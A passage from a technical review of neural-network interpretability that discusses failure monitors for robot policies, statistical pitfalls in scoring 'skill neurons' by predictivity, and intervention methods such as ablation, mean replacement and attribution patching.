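The monitor tracks whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. A logistic regression or similar classifier computes a failure score from these measurements. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, a large part of the score came from the feature for closing the gripper, while no feature for grasping the bowl ever became active. The system reported that the policy had closed the gripper too early.

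A monitor that used named features detected failures about as well as one that used all the activations. With $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, their AUCs were 0.991 and 0.988, respectively. With OpenVLA, the AUCs were equal on two sets of tasks and 0.89 against 0.91 on a third. On a real robot, the confidence intervals for both monitors included chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts within about two seconds.

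Elapsed time alone does not explain the simulated results. With $\pi_{0.5}$, an alarm triggered when an attempt outlasted 95 per cent of the successful ones came 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 steps for the named features.

The system's explanations were less reliable than its alarms. For OpenVLA, it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in their list of concepts. Detection required many features. The monitor for $\pi_{0.5}$ used 4,425 named features covering 31 concepts.

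A feature's name is also not enough to determine how the policy uses it. In OpenVLA, holding one feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for twelve of fourteen movements. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the same intervention on one feature moved the arm opposite to the named direction.

### The case for single neurons

Single neurons have practical advantages over learned features. Scoring them requires only averages and counts from a recording, whereas Ahmed and colleagues had to train each of their OpenVLA autoencoders on three to four million lists of activations and choose how strongly to penalise activity. Autoencoders also lose information, and one of theirs left 22.3 per cent of the variation in OpenVLA's activations unexplained when objects started in new positions. Two autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features,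 so which features are found depends partly on chance.

Neurons are also easier to remove or protect than learned features. An engineer can remove a neuron by deleting its weights, or protect it by keeping those weights from changing. A learned feature is a direction that involves many neurons, so there is no particular set of weights to delete or freeze, and changing any of those neurons also affects other features.

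Even with superposition, some quantities can depend on very few units, as with Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit. Xu and colleagues use superposition to argue that value should be concentrated in few coordinates, because frequent and important features are predicted to get units of their own. Researchers therefore need to test each quantity in each network to see whether it is spread across many units.

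Ahmed and colleagues ran such a test by applying their naming rule to learned features, single activation coordinates and random directions. The table gives the number of concepts for which at least one unit kept its name on new attempts. The ranges cover different tasks, different autoencoders, or coordinates counted separately for high and low values. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the backbone processes the image and the instruction, and the action expert turns random noise into a movement over ten steps.

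| Where they looked | Learned features | Single coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, per task | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real stove task, backbone | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| the same, action expert, last step | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| the same, action expert, first step | 0 | 4 | 0 |

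Learned features did better than single coordinates and feed-forward neurons in almost every case. In OpenVLA, no coordinate or feed-forward neuron kept a concept name. An autoencoder has four times as many features as the layer has coordinates, so it has more chances to match a concept. But luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because no unit kept a name when the researchers shuffled the labels.

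Single coordinates came closest to learned features on concepts about the robot's upcoming movements. In the pot-lifting task, for example, single coordinates matched up to 25 movement concepts, while learned features matched 28 or 29. For concepts about the state of the robot and its surroundings, single coordinates matched only 4, while learned features matched 9 or 10. Ahmed and colleagues explain that many directions in an action expert already track the action it is about to output, while information about the robot's state is spread across coordinates. Single coordinates also matched more concepts than random directions in most comparisons, which agrees with Bau and colleagues' finding that mixing an image network's neurons at random makes concepts harder to find.

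For skill neurons, this comparison is only indirect evidence. The naming rule requires a unit to be active almost only when one concept is true, but the unit can be inactive in up to 95 per cent of the cases where the concept is true. That suits sparse features, which are usually inactive. But a skill neuron can respond to several things and still predict success, as long as all of them are more common in successful attempts. None of the three robot papers ranks single neurons by how well they predict success, and their comparisons of failure detection use all coordinates at once.

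How much superposition matters probably also depends on how much a network has to represent. Lan and colleagues' Meta-World agents receive only a short list of numbers, while OpenVLA must represent images, words and movements in a layer with 4,096 coordinates. A small agent that learns one task may have enough neurons to represent each important quantity in a separate one. This becomes less likely as the same network learns more tasks, and Lan and colleagues' agents are meant to learn several.

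## How a neuron can score highly by chance

A high predictivity score is evidence that a neuron is related to success only if unrelated neurons rarely score as high. How high they score depends mainly on how often the agent succeeds, how many neurons it has and how many separate attempts were recorded. The calculations below are worked examples based on simple assumptions, not published findings about the method.

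### When most steps are successful

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of all steps, and a neuron's activation is above its mean on a share $s$ of them. If the two are unrelated, the share of steps on which they agree is, on average,

$$\mathrm{Acc} = ps + (1-p)(1-s)$$

With $p = s = 0.9$, the accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A neuron that is above its mean on only 10 per cent of steps has an accuracy of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so its score is also 0.82. But if a neuron is above its mean half the time, its score is 0.5 whatever the success rate. Frequent success therefore raises the scores of unrelated neurons with skewed activations. Such neurons are probably common in networks that use the ReLU, because a neuron whose activation is 0 on most steps is above its mean on only a few.

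The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight:

$$\mathrm{BAcc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Pr(a > \bar{a} \mid \text{success}) + \Pr(a \le \bar{a} \mid \text{failure})\big]$$

A researcher can take the larger of this number and one minus it, as with the ordinary score. The table compares an unrelated neuron with a weakly predictive one for an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of steps.

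| | Unrelated neuron | Weakly predictive neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Above its mean on successful steps | 90% | 70% |
| Above its mean on failed steps | 90% | 30% |
| Predictivity score | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The predictivity score ranks the two neurons in the wrong order. If the agent always succeeds, the score reduces to $\max(s, 1-s)$, which measures only skew. Balanced accuracy is undefined in that case because there are no failures, so the researcher would at least notice the problem.

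This matters for Lan and colleagues because training on a Meta-World task could stop once the success rate was stable at 0.9. $p$ would be around 0.9 if they marked success per episode, but lower if they marked it per step, since even a good agent needs time to open the drawer. For example, if opening the drawer takes 100 of the 500 steps in each successful episode and the drawer then stays open, $p$ is 0.72 and the unrelated neuron scores 0.68.

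Wang and colleagues also used plain accuracy, but the two labels are about equally common in data sets such as IMDB, so a neuron unrelated to the label has an accuracy close to 0.5 no matter how skewed its activations are.

### The best of many unrelated neurons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

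*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the model and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations passed the usual 5 per cent significance test, although the model had not been trained. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that these correlations would no longer be significant if they did.

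The same thing can happen when researchers rank an agent's neurons. Suppose a Meta-World network has 2,304 hidden neurons, none of them related to success. A researcher records 100 independent episodes, half of them successful, and compares each neuron's average activation in an episode with the outcome. Each comparison is like a coin toss, so a neuron's number of matches $K$ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$.

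A score of at least 0.68 requires either 68 or more matches or 32 or fewer. Each has a probability of about 0.0002, so the expected number of neurons that score this high is

$$2304 \times 2 \times \Pr(K \ge 68) \approx 0.94$$

On average, then, about one unrelated neuron scores 0.68 or higher. If the neurons are also independent of each other, the expected score of the best one is 0.68 too. The table gives the results for other numbers of episodes, along with the score of the 460th neuron, the lowest in the top fifth.

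| Independent episodes | Best unrelated neuron | 460th unrelated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Many real neurons carry similar signals, so they are not independent. This usually lowers the best score, but not by much. If the 2,304 neurons behaved like 200 independent ones, the best score in 100 episodes would still be about 0.65.

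A neuron is more likely to score highly by chance when the numbers of successes and failures are unequal. Suppose 180 of 200 episodes succeed and 20 fail. Balanced accuracy removes the bias towards skewed neurons, but half of the score depends on the 20 failures. The best of 2,304 neurons unrelated to success would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.71, compared with 0.63 if half the episodes had failed. A researcher ranking the neurons of a very successful agent therefore has to collect many more episodes, or make the task harder so that the agent fails more often.

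The best scores in language models are too high to be due to chance. RoBERTa has roughly 37,000 feed-forward neurons, each scored at 127 prompt tokens, which gives nearly 5 million chances to score well. Even if all these chances were independent, the best score from neurons unrelated to the task would be around 0.54 on the 5,000 IMDB validation reviews, far below the 0.92 that Wang and colleagues found.

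To check for luck, a researcher can select neurons on some episodes and score them again on others. The best of the unrelated neurons would score about 0.68 on the first 100 episodes, but its expected accuracy on the next 100 is 0.5. The researcher should use the first set to decide whether high activation predicts success or failure, and keep that choice for the second. Choosing again on the second set, by taking whichever prediction is more accurate, would raise the unrelated neuron's average score there to 0.54. In neuroscience, selecting and measuring on the same data has also produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

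Testing on new episodes doesn't solve the base-rate problem, though. An unrelated neuron that scores 0.82 because the agent usually succeeds will score about 0.82 again.

### Many steps, few episodes

Lan and colleagues' formula averages over time steps, so chance seems unlikely to change a neuron's score much in a run of 100,000 steps. If the steps were independent, the standard deviation of an unrelated neuron's accuracy would be 0.0016, and the best of 2,304 such neurons would score about 0.51.

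But neighbouring steps are very similar. The drawer stays in the same place throughout an episode, and the hand moves only a little from one step to the next. A standard formula for data that come in groups gives the effective number of independent cases:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of steps, $m$ is the number of steps per episode, and $\rho$ is the correlation, between two steps of the same episode, in whether the neuron matches the outcome. With 100,000 steps in episodes of 500, a correlation of 1 leaves 200 independent cases, one for each episode, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 400. The correlation is 1 if success applies to the whole episode and the neuron responds to something that stays the same throughout, such as the position of the drawer's frame. The best neuron of this kind that is unrelated to success could then score 0.63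 instead of 0.51.

Neuroscientists have run into this problem when looking for neurons that represent how rewarding an action is. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly and at random, then compared them with an unrelated simulation of learning. A standard analysis classified 42 per cent of the simulated neurons as "action-value" neurons, although fewer than 10 per cent should have passed by chance. It also classified 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons, although both recordings came from unrelated experiments.

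The analysis treated trials as independent even though both the firing rates and the learned values changed slowly. Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not help. In an agent with fixed weights, recording more episodes helps because the environment resets each time. Recording more steps of the same episodes adds much less.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest comparing each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that really represents the value of an action should match the values from its own session better. When they applied this test to earlier recordings from rats, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later response to their work, agrees that such slow changes often make a genuine correlation hard to establish.

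For an agent, the equivalent is to shuffle outcomes between episodes. The researcher keeps the activations of each episode together but pairs them with the outcome of another episode, then recalculates every neuron's score and records the highest. After $B$ such shuffles, the probability of getting a score as high as the observed one by chance is approximately

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a highest score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

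*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this formula for tests of interpretability methods in general. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. Using the highest score from each shuffle accounts for the number of neurons and how similar they are. It also takes very little compute, because the agent doesn't have to act again.

If success is marked per step, the researcher should swap whole sequences of successes and failures between episodes of equal length. Shuffling individual steps would break up the long runs of similar steps and make chance scores look lower than they are. A neuron that just becomes more active as an episode goes on can match success well, since drawers are usually open late in an episode. But it would match the swapped sequences almost as well, so it wouldn't pass the test.

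Shuffling works best with balanced accuracy. With plain accuracy and a 90 per cent success rate, a skewed, unrelated neuron would score around 0.82 in almost every shuffle. The weakly predictive neuron, which scores 0.70, would then fail the test.

### Registering success and forecasting it

Scoring only the steps before the outcome separates neurons whose activity predicts success from neurons that only respond to it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to open a drawer, each 200 steps long, and half the attempts succeed. In the successful attempts, the drawer opens at step 121 and stays open. The "open" neuron is active whenever the drawer is open. The "grip" neuron is active from step 61 in successful attempts, when the fingers are firmly behind the handle. It is never active in failed attempts.

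| Steps scored | Outcome used | Open neuron | Grip neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 200 | success at that step | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| first 120 | eventual success | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| step 100 only | eventual success | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the grip neuron loses points because it is active for 60 steps before each success. In the second row, it loses points only because it is inactive for the first 60 steps of successful attempts. Using one step per episode avoids this penalty and the problem of repeated steps, because each episode then counts once.

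The cut-off must be the same for successful and failed attempts. If a researcher cuts each successful attempt when the drawer opens but keeps all 200 steps of the failures, a neuron whose activation rises with the number of steps taken would score 0.63, because only failed attempts have steps after 120. If the researcher cuts every attempt at step 120, the same neuron scores 0.50.

### Easy starting positions

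Even a neuron that predicts success in advance may only be detecting that the drawer is in an easy position. Suppose half the drawers are near the robot and half are far away, and the agent opens 80 per cent of the near ones and 20 per cent of the far ones. A neuron that is active exactly when the drawer is near scores 0.80. Because the correlation is real, the neuron will do just as well on new episodes, and it will pass a shuffling test with enough episodes. Ignoring activations after the outcome doesn't rule it out either, because its activation is fixed from the first step.

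Comparing attempts with the same starting position shows whether the neuron predicts success or only reflects that position. The neuron is always active when the drawer is near and never active when it is far, whether or not the agent succeeds, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 in each group. A researcher could start many attempts from the same saved state and compare those that succeed with those that fail. This requires some randomness, which soft actor-critic provides if the agent samples its actions during the evaluation instead of always taking the average one. With existing recordings, the researcher could instead shuffle outcomes only among episodes with similar starting positions.

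Many things besides the drawer's position can vary along with success. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found a similar problem in a simulated learner that chose between two actions without calculating their values. They simulated neurons whose activity tracked the probability of choosing one of the actions. Because this probability was correlated with the values a researcher would calculate from the learner's behaviour, the standard analysis classified 38 per cent of the neurons as representing a value.

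### Untrained networks as a control

An untrained network can also have neurons that predict success, because even random weights pass on information from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes to read the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations of BERT and of 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat random guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random copies.

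An untrained agent would hardly ever open the drawer, so using one for this control would leave almost no successes to predict. The researcher could instead take the states that the trained agent encountered, feed them to an untrained network of the same design, and score its neurons against the trained agent's outcomes. If the best untrained neurons score as high as the trained ones, the information was easy to get from the input. The trained agent might still use that information, but the score would not be evidence that training had produced a special neuron for the skill.

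Another control replaces the outcome with random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and tested how well a probe could learn them. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. Probes trained on one layer of the language model ELMo and on a random representation predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy, but the ELMo probe had much higher selectivity.

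*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this control because a simple lookup table can solve the random task for every word it has already seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on such a task fell substantially when the probes read a random model, so the result depends on the representation as well as the probe. The control is also less necessary for single neurons, because the predictivity score has no trained probe that could memorise labels. High scores by chance come mostly from choosing among thousands of neurons, and shuffling already tests for that.

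The table compares the checks that Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues describe.

| Check | Wang and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | baseline from training data, score from validation data | no |
| Shuffled outcomes | no | no |
| Balanced accuracy | no, but most labels are about equally common | no |
| Matched starting states | not applicable | no |
| Untrained network | yes | no |

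Wang and colleagues used separate data, but this only partly addresses selection bias because they chose and scored the neurons on the same validation set. With thousands of examples, reusing the set makes little difference. They also found that the top neurons of untrained models were far less predictive on most tasks.

The neurons Lan and colleagues selected did better than random ones on all three pairs of tasks they tested. If the ranking were noise, the top fifth should do no better than a random fifth, so this is some evidence against luck. But it doesn't rule out the base-rate problem. At a success rate of 90 per cent, the ranking favours neurons with skewed activations, and protecting those might help an agent for reasons unrelated to how well they predict success. Repeating the experiment with neurons ranked by balanced accuracy would be an easy way to test this.

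## Whether a neuron that predicts success helps to produce it

A neuron can pass every check for chance and still contribute nothing to success. Suppose two neurons in the drawer agent have identical incoming weights, so their activations are always equal. The next layer multiplies the first neuron's activation by a large weight and the second's by zero, so only the first can affect how the hand moves. Both neurons still get the same predictivity score, because the score doesn't depend on outgoing weights. Even deleting all of a neuron's outgoing connections in RoBERTa would not change its predictivity for the same soft prompts.

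Intervention-based methods change a neuron's activation while the network runs and measure the effect on behaviour. If the success rate falls when a researcher silences one neuron and changes nothing else, success depended on that neuron. A recording can't establish this, because the activation and the success may share a cause, such as an easy starting position. Interventions can also find neurons that correlation misses, such as the contact neuron in the earlier example. If the agent starts to pull only when that neuron is active, silencing it would make every attempt fail.

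Intervening on every neuron individually would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues shortlisted neurons by correlation and intervened only on groups of them. Recording all of RoBERTa's activations on the 13,470 validation sentences of SST-2 takes 13,470 runs, while silencing each of its roughly 37,000 feed-forward neurons in turn on the same sentences would take about 500 million.

When the network controls an agent, the researcher also needs new episodes for each test, because one changed action can alter every later state. Testing all 2,304 hidden neurons of a Meta-World actor on 50 episodes of 500 steps each would take 57.6 million simulated steps, which is a lot but conceivable because the networks are small.

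Silencing a single neuron can also fail to reveal its contribution. If the next layer used both of the identical neurons above, either might be enough on its own, so silencing only one would have no effect. Researchers therefore need to silence groups of neurons as well.

### Noise, zeros and averages

Different ways of disturbing a neuron can give different answers. One way is to add random noise to its activation, but the result depends on the size of the noise relative to the neuron's usual range. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would mask most of the variation in a neuron whose activation ranges from 0 to 0.2, but it would hardly affect one that ranges from 0 to 10.

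Another test is to set the neuron's activation to zero, which is what "silencing" usually means. This can harm performance for reasons that have little to do with what the neuron signals. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.2 in successful attempts and 4.8 in failed ones, and the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 4)$, which gives 1.2 or 0.8. Setting $a$ to zero changes the result to 0, a value that later layers have never received from this unit. If the agent then fails, the cause may be the loss of the constant part, about 1, rather than the loss of the difference between 1.2 and 0.8.

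Replacing the activation with its mean, here 5, removes only the difference, so the next layer always computes 1. But the mean can also be a value that never occurs naturally, such as 0.5 for a neuron whose activation is always 0 or 1.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) avoid setting a neuron's activation to zero in their main experiments, because this can lower performance for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. Instead, they replace the activation with the same neuron's activation on a slightly different version of the problem. This keeps each activation within its normal range, but the network might never produce the resulting combination of activations on its own.

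Some networks tolerate zeroing much better than others. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, zeroed whole layers of robot policies, one layer at a time. In the policy X-VLA, this reduced the success rate to 0 on all four sets of tasks, whichever layer they zeroed. In SmolVLA, zeroing a layer of the part that generates movements lowered the average success rate on one of those sets only from 74.8 to 71.0 per cent. It would therefore be worth testing mean replacement, too, on the value neurons of Xu and colleagues, whose zeroing greatly reduced a language model's accuracy at mathematics.

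### Estimating the effect from gradients

Researchers can use gradients to approximate the effect of changing each neuron, which takes less computation than a separate run for each. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all neurons in one backward pass.

Han and colleagues use a method called attribution patching, which compares two versions of a problem. For example, "86 + 15 =" has the answer 101, and "86 + 16 =" has the answer 102. The score for neuron $i$ is

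$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\mathrm{original}} - z_i^{\mathrm{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each version and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative one. The gradient $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is the rate at which this preference changes with the neuron's activation.

If the activation is 1.2 on the original problem and 0.4 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.5, the attribution is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Replacing 1.2 with 0.4 would lower the model's preference for 101 by about 0.4. If the preference was initially 3, the model would still answer 101.

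Attribution patching gives a neuron a high score only if its activation differs between the two versions and its gradient is non-zero. The second of the two identical neurons would score zero because it has no influence on the output. A neuron that is equally active on both versions also scores zero, even if the model can't do addition without it, so attribution patching would miss a neuron like the contact neuron, just as the predictivity score does.

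Gradients can also misrepresent a neuron's effect when the output does not change in proportion to the activation. Suppose the probability of a correct answer rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.9. If the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the activation to 0 would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.3.

Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient over $m$ steps between zero and the neuron's actual activation $a$:

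$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{a}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\left(\frac{k\,a}{m}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the output of interest, such as the probability of the correct answer. In the example, the gradient is 0.6 for the first half of the steps and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.3. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 0.6, the exact effect of zeroing. The method therefore shares zeroing's drawback of measuring the effect relative to an activation that may never occur.

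### Adding noise to the most predictive neurons

To test whether RoBERTa depends on its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 to more and more neurons, either starting with the most predictive ones or choosing them in random order. On the tweet data set, accuracy fell much faster when they started with the most predictive neurons. They found the same pattern on their other six tasks and repeated each experiment with five separately trained soft prompts.

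The soft prompt might have created this dependence, since its training could have taught the model to route information through particular neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore adapted RoBERTa in two other ways that leave the neurons' weights unchanged. BitFit trains only the biases, and the other method trains small extra layers between the existing ones. With both methods, noise in the neurons found with prompt tuning still reduced performance more than noise in random neurons. This is good evidence that the neurons matter to RoBERTa's performance and not only to the soft prompts.

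The damage from adding noise to a group of predictive neurons is weaker evidence about any individual neuron. A few important neurons could cause most of the damage while many others merely carry the same signal. The difference from random neurons also has other possible explanations. Ackermann and Ohmer found the most predictive neurons mostly in the upper layers, where noise may be more harmful because fewer layers remain to correct it. The same amount of noise also has a larger effect when a neuron has large outgoing weights. Comparing each predictive neuron with a random one from the same layer, with a similar range of activation and similar outgoing weights, would remove these differences.

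Other research seems to contradict the result. According to Wang and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) that selective neurons were about as important as non-selective ones. If so, a network does not necessarily rely on a neuron just because it clearly distinguishes one kind of input from the others.

Wang and colleagues think the main reason for the disagreement, apart from the different experimental set-ups, is how each group measures selectivity. They tested this by ranking RoBERTa's neurons by the older "selectivity index" and adding noise to them in that order. The top neurons in this ranking were no more important than random ones, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but the top neurons in the predictivity ranking were significantly more important on every task.

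This reply is convincing for RoBERTa, because the two tests differ only in how they rank neurons. It doesn't explain why one measure works and the other doesn't, or show that predictivity would have found the important neurons in the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. It also means that evidence for one measure of selectivity can't be applied to another. Lan and colleagues' score for agents is close to the predictivity score, but a similar formula could give different results in a network that controls a robot.

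### Active neurons that a model doesn't need

Some researchers select neurons by how active they are on a certain kind of input, without using labels or task success. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested whether the neurons characteristic of a language are also the ones a model needs for that language. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested it in English, Chinese and Vietnamese.

For each language, they compared three equally large groups of neurons, one of which was chosen at random. An existing method called LAPE selected another group by how likely neurons were to be active on texts in each language. Their own method, CRANE, selected the remaining group by relevance. CRANE distributes the model's output score backwards through the layers, and each neuron's share is its relevance $R$. It then selects neurons whose relevance is unusually concentrated in a few of the texts in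 one language, as measured by the kurtosis, $\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]/\sigma^4$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R$.

Le and Li then set each group to zero and tested the model in the language concerned. The table lists its accuracy in per cent.

| Language | No neurons zeroed | Selected by activation (LAPE) | Selected by relevance (CRANE) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
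| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 34.8 | 42.5 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 22.3 | 36.0 |

Zeroing the neurons selected by activation made almost no difference, and in Vietnamese the model did slightly better without them. These neurons mattered less than random ones in all three languages. So a neuron typical of English texts is not necessarily one the model needs to answer English questions.

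The results are less clear for relevance. Le and Li use one measure that combines damage to the target language with the sparing of other languages, and write that CRANE beats both alternatives in every setting. But in Chinese it scored 0.08, lower than the 0.15 for the random neurons. The neurons selected by relevance for English mattered for other languages too, since zeroing them also lowered the Vietnamese score to 28.1 per cent. When Le and Li zeroed the same neurons in the chat version of Llama 2, the quality of its free-form answers fell more in Vietnamese (from 7.0 to 3.2) than in English (from 8.0 to 5.9), as rated by GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 10.

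Llama 2's accuracy in Chinese and Vietnamese was also not much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing on a test with four options, so it had little room to fall.

This does not apply directly to skill neurons, since LAPE uses only activity and Wang and colleagues compare activity with the correct label. But it is a reason not to judge a neuron's importance from recordings of its activity alone.

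### A robot that encodes the wrong object for its actions

A network can also contain exactly the information that a task requires but act on something else. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, studied four policies that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. All four had success rates of at least 98 per cent on simulated tasks in which the robot has to pick up a certain object. The researchers then changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach, without changing the scene. They also tested two of the policies on a real robot.

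The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot clearly went for each object.

| Policy | Setting | Object in the new instruction | Object in the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM | simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
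| GR00T N1.7 | real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The policies had apparently learned which object to pick up in each scene, and they mostly ignored instructions that named a different one. Yet linear probes on the internal representations of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

The policies did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same set of tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. The wording affected how often the robot succeeded but rarely changed which object it chose.

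The probes' success is not very surprising, because they read the representations of the instruction's words, which include the object's name. It shows that the name enters the network and that the network doesn't erase it, but not that the information reaches the part that generates movements. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the causal mechanism behind the failure.

Even so, the experiment illustrates how a correlation can mislead us about what controls an agent. In the original tasks, the robot picks up the tomato sauce in nearly all the trials where the instruction names it, so a neuron that is active whenever the instruction names the sauce would predict the robot's choice almost perfectly. Anyone who saw only these trials could conclude that the neuron directs the arm. Changing the instruction would activate a different neuron, but the arm would usually still go to the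 sauce.

This intervention changes the input instead of a neuron, so it is easy to carry out on a real robot. It can show that a neuron's signal doesn't determine an action, as in this example. But if the robot had followed the new instruction, the test wouldn't have shown which neuron was responsible, because a new instruction changes many activations at once.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

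Some methods search for neurons by intervening on them or by estimating what an intervention would do. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, looked for "good" neurons that help a language model with a task and "bad" neurons that hinder it. They used integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Because a model can guess right, they asked every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and added up each neuron's scores. They also discarded neurons that appeared to help with some questions and hinder others.

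They then tested the selected neurons on 100 other questions per task. To make the model worse, they set good neurons to zero and doubled the activations of bad ones. To make it better, they did the opposite. They changed only 100 neurons at a time, about 0.03 per cent of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 2 7B. On average over four tasks, from recognising names to common-sense reasoning, the first change lowered the model's accuracy by 51.4 per cent of its original value, and the second raised it by 16.7 per cent. Changing only good neurons lowered accuracy by 42.1 per cent, and changing only bad ones lowered it by 44.6 per cent.

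In three language models, changing the 100 most active neurons had almost no effect, never moving accuracy by more than 2 per cent in the intended direction on any of the four tasks. Like the results for LAPE, this shows that high activity is a poor guide to which neurons a model's performance depends on.

Li and colleagues tried several mixtures of good and bad neurons and reported the best result for each method, which somewhat inflates the figures. But they did the same with random neurons, which had almost no effect, so the choice of mixture can't account for a fall of 51.4 per cent.

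The sign of a neuron's correlation with success does not determine whether the neuron helps or harms performance. Suppose a neuron in the drawer agent is less active in successful attempts. It may push the hand in the wrong direction, in which case silencing it would help. Or it may signal that the hand is too low, and silencing it would do harm because the next layer uses that signal to raise the hand. Wang and colleagues' score would rank the neuron the same way in both cases because it counts positive and negative correlations equally.

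Han and colleagues also followed their gradient estimates with real interventions. They applied attribution patching to six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on an alternative version of that second task.

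Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent when the two tasks belonged to the same area and 2.5 per cent when they belonged to different areas. This comparison is better than one with random neurons because both groups consist of neurons that matter for some task, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the fall. The results were similar when Han and colleagues used zeros or means as replacements.

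### Inferring which units were necessary

Ordinary silencing experiments measure how well a network performs when certain units are off. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) instead infers which units were probably on, given that the network answered correctly. The study used a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals. A layer of 24 units specifies which kind of feature to predict, such as an animal's category.

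A mask $m$ is a list of 24 zeros and ones that determines which of these units are off and which are on. If the network has an accuracy of $p(m)$ on a task with mask $m$, the method gives the mask a probability proportional to its odds:

$$P(m \mid \text{task}, \text{correct}) = \frac{p(m)/(1-p(m))}{\sum_{m'} p(m')/(1-p(m'))}$$

Using odds instead of accuracies enlarges the differences between masks. An accuracy of 0.95 has odds of 19, while an accuracy of 0.5 has odds of 1. A unit that is on with a probability near 1 is necessary for the task, one with a probability near 0 lowers performance, and one with a probability near 0.5 makes little difference by itself.

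This can reveal a backup. Suppose the network does well as long as at least one of two units is on.

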